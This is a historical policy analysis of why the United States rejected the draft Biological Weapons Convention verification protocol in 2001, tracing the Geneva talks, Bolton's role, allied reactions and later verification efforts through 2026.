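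When Tierney asked what further protection the United States wanted, Mahley replied that the safeguards should be mandatory and apply to every kind of on-site activity. Taken literally, his answer would have made the sampling ban and the site's control over access cover challenge investigations too, the part of the protocol that American officials thought most useful. Washington had already proposed in February 2001 that a state under field investigation could refuse to give inspectors a sample. Stronger protection for American companies would also have helped cheats, who Lacey had warned could use managed access to hide evidence.

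### False accusations

Shays feared that governments that were themselves breaking the BWC would accuse American companies and demand inspections. Mahley corrected him on one point, saying that the inspectors would be international civil servants, not officials of the accusing country. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, made a similar mistake on CNN on 28 July. Pearson and colleagues report that he said the draft would let "Libyan and Iraqi inspectors" into American drug companies.

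Mahley agreed that nothing could stop a government from making a false charge. In 1997 Cuba had accused the United States of attacking it with the insect *Thrips palmi*. American officials had to answer the charge at a special meeting of BWC members, and Mahley said the other governments believed them. He thought a single company would find it harder to clear its name, even if nobody proved the accusation.

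Leonard expected the Executive Council's votes to block requests made purely for propaganda. Lacey agreed that the draft's protections would be "sufficient to protect the United States from frivolous inspections". His concession largely answers the fear that Shays and Wolfowitz expressed, but not Mahley's worry about random visits, which needed no vote.

### The drug industry's position

The main trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), had long opposed random visits to its members' plants but accepted that inspectors might come to investigate a specific accusation. It was open to some cooperation. One of its officials and managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome wrote an article with Rosenberg and another member of the Federation of American Scientists, an organisation that favoured a strong protocol. Rosenberg says the article proposed further safeguards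 for companies that Congress could write into American law.

The US law implementing the CWC offered a precedent. Companies had worried that officials at an inspection would report unrelated problems to other agencies, such as workplace safety or environmental regulators. Mahley told the subcommittee that the law addressed this by barring officials from passing on what they saw to American regulators. Such safeguards did not need other governments' agreement, so the United States could have added them without reopening Tóth's text.

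By the summer of 2001, according to Rosenberg, industry groups were avoiding a public position on the text because they did not want to be blamed by either side. She accuses American officials of encouraging industry's complaints and using them as cover for their own objections. European drug companies, some of them part of the same multinational groups, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol.

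Reporters in Geneva suspected that the industry had driven the decision. Mahley called this incorrect. In the Washington File transcript of his press conference, he says the cost to drug companies was one part of the assessment, but the decision was based on the judgement of all the agencies involved. He also doubted that the industry opposed every kind of international agreement. At the July hearing, he had said that his government consulted the companies regularly from the start of the talks and adjusted its negotiating positions in response, though not always as far as they wanted.

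The industry therefore had influence, but there is little sign that it decided the outcome. If company secrets had been the main obstacle, the simplest remedy would have been to ask for an exemption for drug companies. When Kucinich asked Mahley whether they should have one, Mahley thought it would make little difference to the existing draft, but he was personally against it because the companies' plants were clearly relevant to biological production.

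### Export controls

The Australia Group, which had about 30 members in 2001, coordinates national controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but each member decides what to sell and to whom. China, Iran and Pakistan were among the countries that had criticised these controls. Some governments argued that a state which accepted the protocol's declarations and inspections would have shown good faith, so other members would have no reason to refuse it equipment. In the week of the American announcement, one delegation said that parallel export control regimes "have to be dissolved" among the protocol's members once it took effect, a demand Mahley quoted in his speech.

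Tóth's text did not contain the demand. Article 7, on exports, would have required every member to review its rules on transferring agents, toxins and equipment, and to introduce new ones if necessary. Pearson and colleagues therefore thought the protocol would extend export controls to countries that had none. Rosenberg says the article gave only guidelines on how to run the controls and left each state free to decide how to apply them. If one state complained about another's refusal to sell, the two could discuss it only if both agreed, and nobody could impose a settlement.

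Mahley himself accepted most of this. He told Tierney that sections A to D of Article 7 largely reflected Western values, and that he believed the United States would be prepared to support the article if it stopped there. He objected to section E, under which the protocol's first review conference was to decide whether to ban exports of all biological materials to countries outside the protocol.

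His first reason was that the conference could adopt the ban by a two-thirds vote, so the United States might be unable to stop it. His second was that he believed such a ban would violate Article X of the BWC, which gives members the right to exchange materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. The ban would deny this right to BWC members that stayed out of the protocol, which might have included the United States if the Senate had refused to ratify.

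This was a reasonable objection to a specific clause, but the rest of the draft did not depend on that clause. It only put the question of a ban on the agenda of a later meeting. Leonard, who wanted the protocol finished, told the subcommittee that he supported changing the clause and thought the change was achievable.

Mahley also feared that other governments would use ambiguities elsewhere in the text to bring back the demands that Western negotiators had kept out of Article 7, and he said that several already wanted to reopen that article. More talks might therefore produce a worse text, which gave the United States some reason to accept the existing wording rather than keep negotiating. This does not support the senior official's claim that the draft itself put export controls at risk.

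### Ratification

Mahley's remaining objection was that the draft broke several conditions for Senate approval, though he did not list them in his speech. He conceded that other states could in theory abuse some of the provisions he wanted. Pearson and colleagues replied that such provisions would weaken the protocol for everyone. They noted that the Senate had attached 28 conditions to its approval of the CWC, and that the executive branch had since done little to prepare the Senate for a biological protocol.

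## John Bolton, the allies and the end of the talks

When the session opened in Geneva on 23 July 2001, nearly every delegation was willing to finish the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that over the first two days speakers backed it on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part. Two more did so on the morning of 25 July, shortly before Mahley spoke. This support did not commit them to every clause. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) mentions a suspicion that a few states, expecting the United States to refuse, were trying to "score cheap points".

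John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in a 2002 speech in Tokyo, *The U.S. Position on the Biological Weapons Convention*, that several other governments had also urged the United States to support the draft because it was "better than nothing" (Bolton, 2002). He did not name them. The European Union had publicly restated its commitment to a protocol on 11 June 2001.

### The reactions

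Canada, Japan, South Africa and Cuba were the first to comment on Mahley's announcement. On 26 July Belgium replied for the EU and eleven associated countries. It disagreed with the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and that nothing could make Tóth's text acceptable. It also asked to see the promised American alternatives well before the November conference. In private, some diplomats doubted that there were any, and compared the promise to the one Washington had made after rejecting the Kyoto climate agreement.

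Australia answered Mahley's arguments more directly. It said absolute verification was impossible, but the protocol would make cheating harder and adequately protect secrets. It also pointed out that the United States was not the only obstacle. Some delegations had never shown much urgency, and others wanted weaker inspections or an end to export controls.

South Africa spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. In a mild statement, it expressed regret and asked "the major negotiating partner in particular" to keep working. Russia said it was disappointed and that its own position had not changed.

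Cuba and Iran were the harshest critics. Iran accused the United States of "ignoring all rules of the game" and said Washington could have saved everyone years of work by admitting earlier that it doubted the whole idea. Iran had also resisted Tóth's text that spring, so its complaint may not have been entirely sincere. China and India joined the non-aligned statement, but neither had commented publicly on its own by 3 August.

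Rissanen thought the reactions were restrained partly because press reports had prepared everyone for the news. She also suspected that some countries were saving their criticism for the Ad Hoc Group's official report.

### Why the others stopped

The United States could block any text in the Ad Hoc Group, and most other delegations did not want to finish the protocol without the Americans anyway. Brazil said verification had to be universal to be effective, especially in biology, and Iran said any protocol needed to include every country with advanced biotechnology.

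The United States was the most important of those countries. In Tokyo, Bolton said that American industry created more than half of the world's new medicines each year. If the others had gone ahead without the United States, they would have opened their laboratories and companies to visits while the largest biotechnology industry was exempt.

The delegations spent the rest of the session trying to write a report on their work since 1996. They agreed on most of it, including that the Ad Hoc Group's mandate was still valid, according to an official close to the talks cited in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. But they could not agree on whether the report should blame the United States, even indirectly. The session ended on 17 August without a report and with no further talks scheduled before the November conference.

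### Bolton's part in the decision

Bolton became under secretary on 11 May 2001. By then Mahley's review had been under way for about three months, and the press had already reported that Washington would reject the draft. The *New York Times* published the review team's recommendation nine days after Bolton took office, so he had little time to shape the review's findings. He could still have influenced the final decision, since he held the State Department's senior arms control post while the administration was making it.

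Later writers gave Bolton a large share of the responsibility. The Arms Control Association's *Bolton Hearings Highlight Internal Differences on Cuba's Biological Weapons*, published in 2005, says he "had led" the administration's effort to reject the protocol. Tucker's book review *Biological Weapons Breakdown* suggests that the rejection may be one of Bolton's "more enduring legacies". Neither article describes what he did between May and July.

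Bolton told reporters in Geneva on 19 November 2001 that the agencies had not disagreed about rejecting the protocol (U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, *Transcript*, 2001). He said the officials who had spent seven years on the talks had told him about the protocol's defects, and that they had raised the same points under Clinton. He added that the administration had not sought a decision, but the negotiators had forced it to take a position by making the November conference their deadline.

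This matches what Mahley said in July, when he credited the judgement of all the agencies. Both men had reason to present the decision as a technical one, but the dates of the review support their account. The evidence suggests that Bolton endorsed a recommendation officials had already largely prepared. It does not rule out that he pressed for an uncompromising refusal, "even with changes".

Bolton was less consistent about inspections than he appeared in his speeches. In 2002 he drafted a speech accusing Cuba of working on biological weapons and calling for international inspectors to monitor Cuban sites. Christian Westermann, a State Department intelligence analyst, suggested cutting the call for inspectors. Westermann later told Senate staff that it conflicted with the administration's policy on the protocol and its doubts about whether inspections could expose hidden programmes. The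 speech Bolton delivered did not include the call.

### The review conference

The fifth review conference opened on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September and soon after anthrax letters had killed several people in the United States. Bolton presented the American alternatives to the protocol. He wanted states to make work on biological weapons a crime, improve their extradition agreements, tighten security around dangerous microbes and adopt a code of conduct for scientists. He also wanted them to accept international inspectors if the UN Secretary-General decided to investigate a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack.

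Bolton told reporters that the protocol had addressed "very few" of these ideas. But the draft had its own procedures for investigating outbreaks and alleged attacks, and Pearson and colleagues say it would also have required states to pass criminal laws. Bolton saw speed as the advantage of the new package, because countries could pass their own laws without years of negotiation.

Bolton's speech is better known for its accusations. According to USINFO's *Text* (2001), he said that Iraq and North Korea were violating the BWC and that Iran had probably produced biological weapons. He also said Libya and Syria had offensive research programmes and Sudan was increasingly interested in starting one. Syria had not ratified the BWC and Sudan had not joined it. Bolton said Washington would raise its concerns with some other governments privately.

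A reporter repeatedly asked whether the United States would pursue these charges through the BWC's procedures, as Cuba had done with its complaint in 1997. Bolton said he felt no need to, because American information was good enough to justify the charges. Another reporter asked whether talks on a wider protocol could continue alongside the American proposals. Bolton replied that the draft was "dead in our view" and would not be revived.

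Bolton also claimed that many of the governments criticising the rejection had privately shared America's doubts, calling the draft "flawed" or "better than nothing". But in Tokyo he said that states had used "better than nothing" when urging Washington to support the draft, so the phrase is poor evidence that they welcomed the rejection. In the same speech he said that several nations had privately thanked the United States for rejecting the draft, but he named none of them, which makes the claim hard to check.

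By the last day, 7 December, delegates had largely agreed on several measures for the conference's final declaration, many of them from the American list. They were still arguing about non-aligned proposals on trade and about how the declaration should refer to violations, with Iran leading the opposition to the American wording. The United States then proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that no other country wanted to end the mandate.

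Bolton defended the timing by saying "this is the last day, and that's when you negotiate", and said the Americans had hinted at the move for weeks. This claim has some support, because on 19 November he had told reporters that Washington wanted to "get away from both the protocol and the Ad Hoc group". But a European official said the formal proposal came "out of the blue", and the Americans had not mentioned it at a meeting of Western countries earlier that day. Another European official called this "sabotage". The delegates suspended the conference until the following November.

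A State Department official told Brugger that the conference was already in trouble because of disputes over violations and trade, and that some EU and non-aligned states had used the American proposal as an excuse to blame Washington. Those disputes might well have prevented a declaration, but the proposal came so late that delegates had no time to find out whether they could settle them.

The US position then hardened. Meier reports in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* that in September 2002 Bolton told allies that the United States wanted no meetings of BWC members before 2006. He told them he would name violators again if the resumed conference was not "very short".

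Tóth, now president of the review conference, wrote a one-page compromise. BWC members would meet once a year from 2003 to 2005 to discuss national laws and the security of microbes in the first year, disease surveillance and responses to alleged attacks in the second, and codes of conduct for scientists in the third. Any conclusions would need consensus. The Western allies feared another collapse and presented the paper as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. India, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico and Cuba had misgivings but gave way within four days.

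The United States had to accept three meetings it had not wanted, but it kept a new protocol off their agenda. The compromise did not end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so the group still existed legally, although it no longer met. The record is much clearer on Bolton's part in blocking further negotiations than on his part in the July decision.

### Had the talks already failed?

In *The BWC Protocol* (2004), Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have collapsed even without the American refusal. He traces the problem to their 1994 mandate. To get consensus, Western states had let Russia add the definition of terms to the agenda and developing countries add trade and scientific cooperation. Russia then proposed threshold quantities of dangerous agents, below which a site would be presumed to comply. Ward thought this would create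 legal cover for weapons work.

Ward says these states renewed their demands when they saw Tóth's text in April 2001. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds, and Iran said there would be no protocol without a settlement on transfers of equipment and materials. On 4 May a group that included all of these states except Russia called for an immediate return to the rolling text. Any of them could block consensus, so Ward concludes that the West had to either abandon the talks or accept a harmful protocol.

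The events of July weaken this argument. By then nearly all delegations had accepted Tóth's text as the basis for negotiation. Even Iran said on 26 July that a consensus had been emerging to discuss the text thoroughly and make that session the final one.

Mexico's behaviour also suggests that the May demands were not all final. In May it joined China, Iran and six other countries in calling for binding export rules in the protocol. On 3 August it said it had come to the session ready to negotiate, and described the broad support for Tóth's text as a clear sign that delegations wanted to conclude the talks. The May statements also came while Washington was refusing to say whether it would take part, and that refusal had made China and others reluctant to bargain.

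However, the support in July does not show that agreement was close. Tucker was reviewing a 2005 book by Jez Littlewood, who had worked for the secretariat of the talks and attended the official sessions. Littlewood calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure, but also says the draft was "not a done deal waiting for U.S. approval". According to Tucker, 28 states had asked for 87 changes, some of which contradicted each other, and had threatened to block consensus if they did not get them.

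Littlewood also believes that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia secretly welcomed the American decision, which would help to explain why China and India said so little. Tucker adds that these states could not have stopped the protocol if Washington had supported it. That is a political judgement, since the consensus rule gave each of them a veto, but they would have had to use it openly against the United States, its allies and many developing countries.

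Ward therefore shows that a good agreement was uncertain, not that it was impossible. If he was right about Iran and China, the United States could have kept negotiating and left them to refuse. Bolton objected that many states would have used the extra time to make the draft worse, but the United States could have blocked a worse text in August as easily as it blocked Tóth's in July. Washington was also partly responsible for the earlier trouble, by Ward's own account. He says that American agencies were so divided from 1995 to 2000 that the United States could not lead the Western countries, which left them unable to jointly resist the other side's demands.

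### Would the Clinton administration have accepted it?

On 29 July 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration "probably would have come to the same conclusion". Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for Clinton's National Security Council, denied this on 24 August. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bioweapons treaty*, she wrote that her colleagues also thought the BWC was strictly unverifiable, but aimed to deter cheating by making it riskier and more expensive. She thought the draft achieved this while protecting American secrets, and that the Clinton administration "would have embraced the protocol".

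Some evidence supports Powell's claim. Ward describes a long struggle between officials who wanted a protocol modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention and others who wanted something much more modest. Many of the objections of 2001 came from career officials who had also served under Clinton. But Ward also writes that by 2000 American policy had moved towards broader declarations and random visits. Mahley's confident testimony in September 2000 about protecting secrets also counts against Powell's claim.

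Tóth issued his text ten weeks after Clinton left office, so the Clinton administration never had to decide on it. Harris wrote only that the administration would have worked with its allies "to try to produce a successful conclusion". It would very probably have kept negotiating, whereas Mahley ruled out any amendment. It is much less certain that the administration would have accepted the final text or persuaded the Senate to ratify it.

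### American policy since 2002

The Obama administration did not reverse the decision. In December 2009 its under secretary for arms control, Ellen Tauscher, told BWC members in Geneva that the United States would not try to revive the protocol talks. On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a long-standing observer of BWC meetings, reports that no detailed plan followed. At an American event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, officials described many possible uses of AI but did not explain how such a system would work.

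BWC members put verification back on their agenda in 2022 by creating a working group, which also decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the group's draft report. The report would set up another group to work on compliance and verification. Delegates were still discussing whether any resulting measures could be legally binding, and the United States had raised questions about this. Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft. The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.
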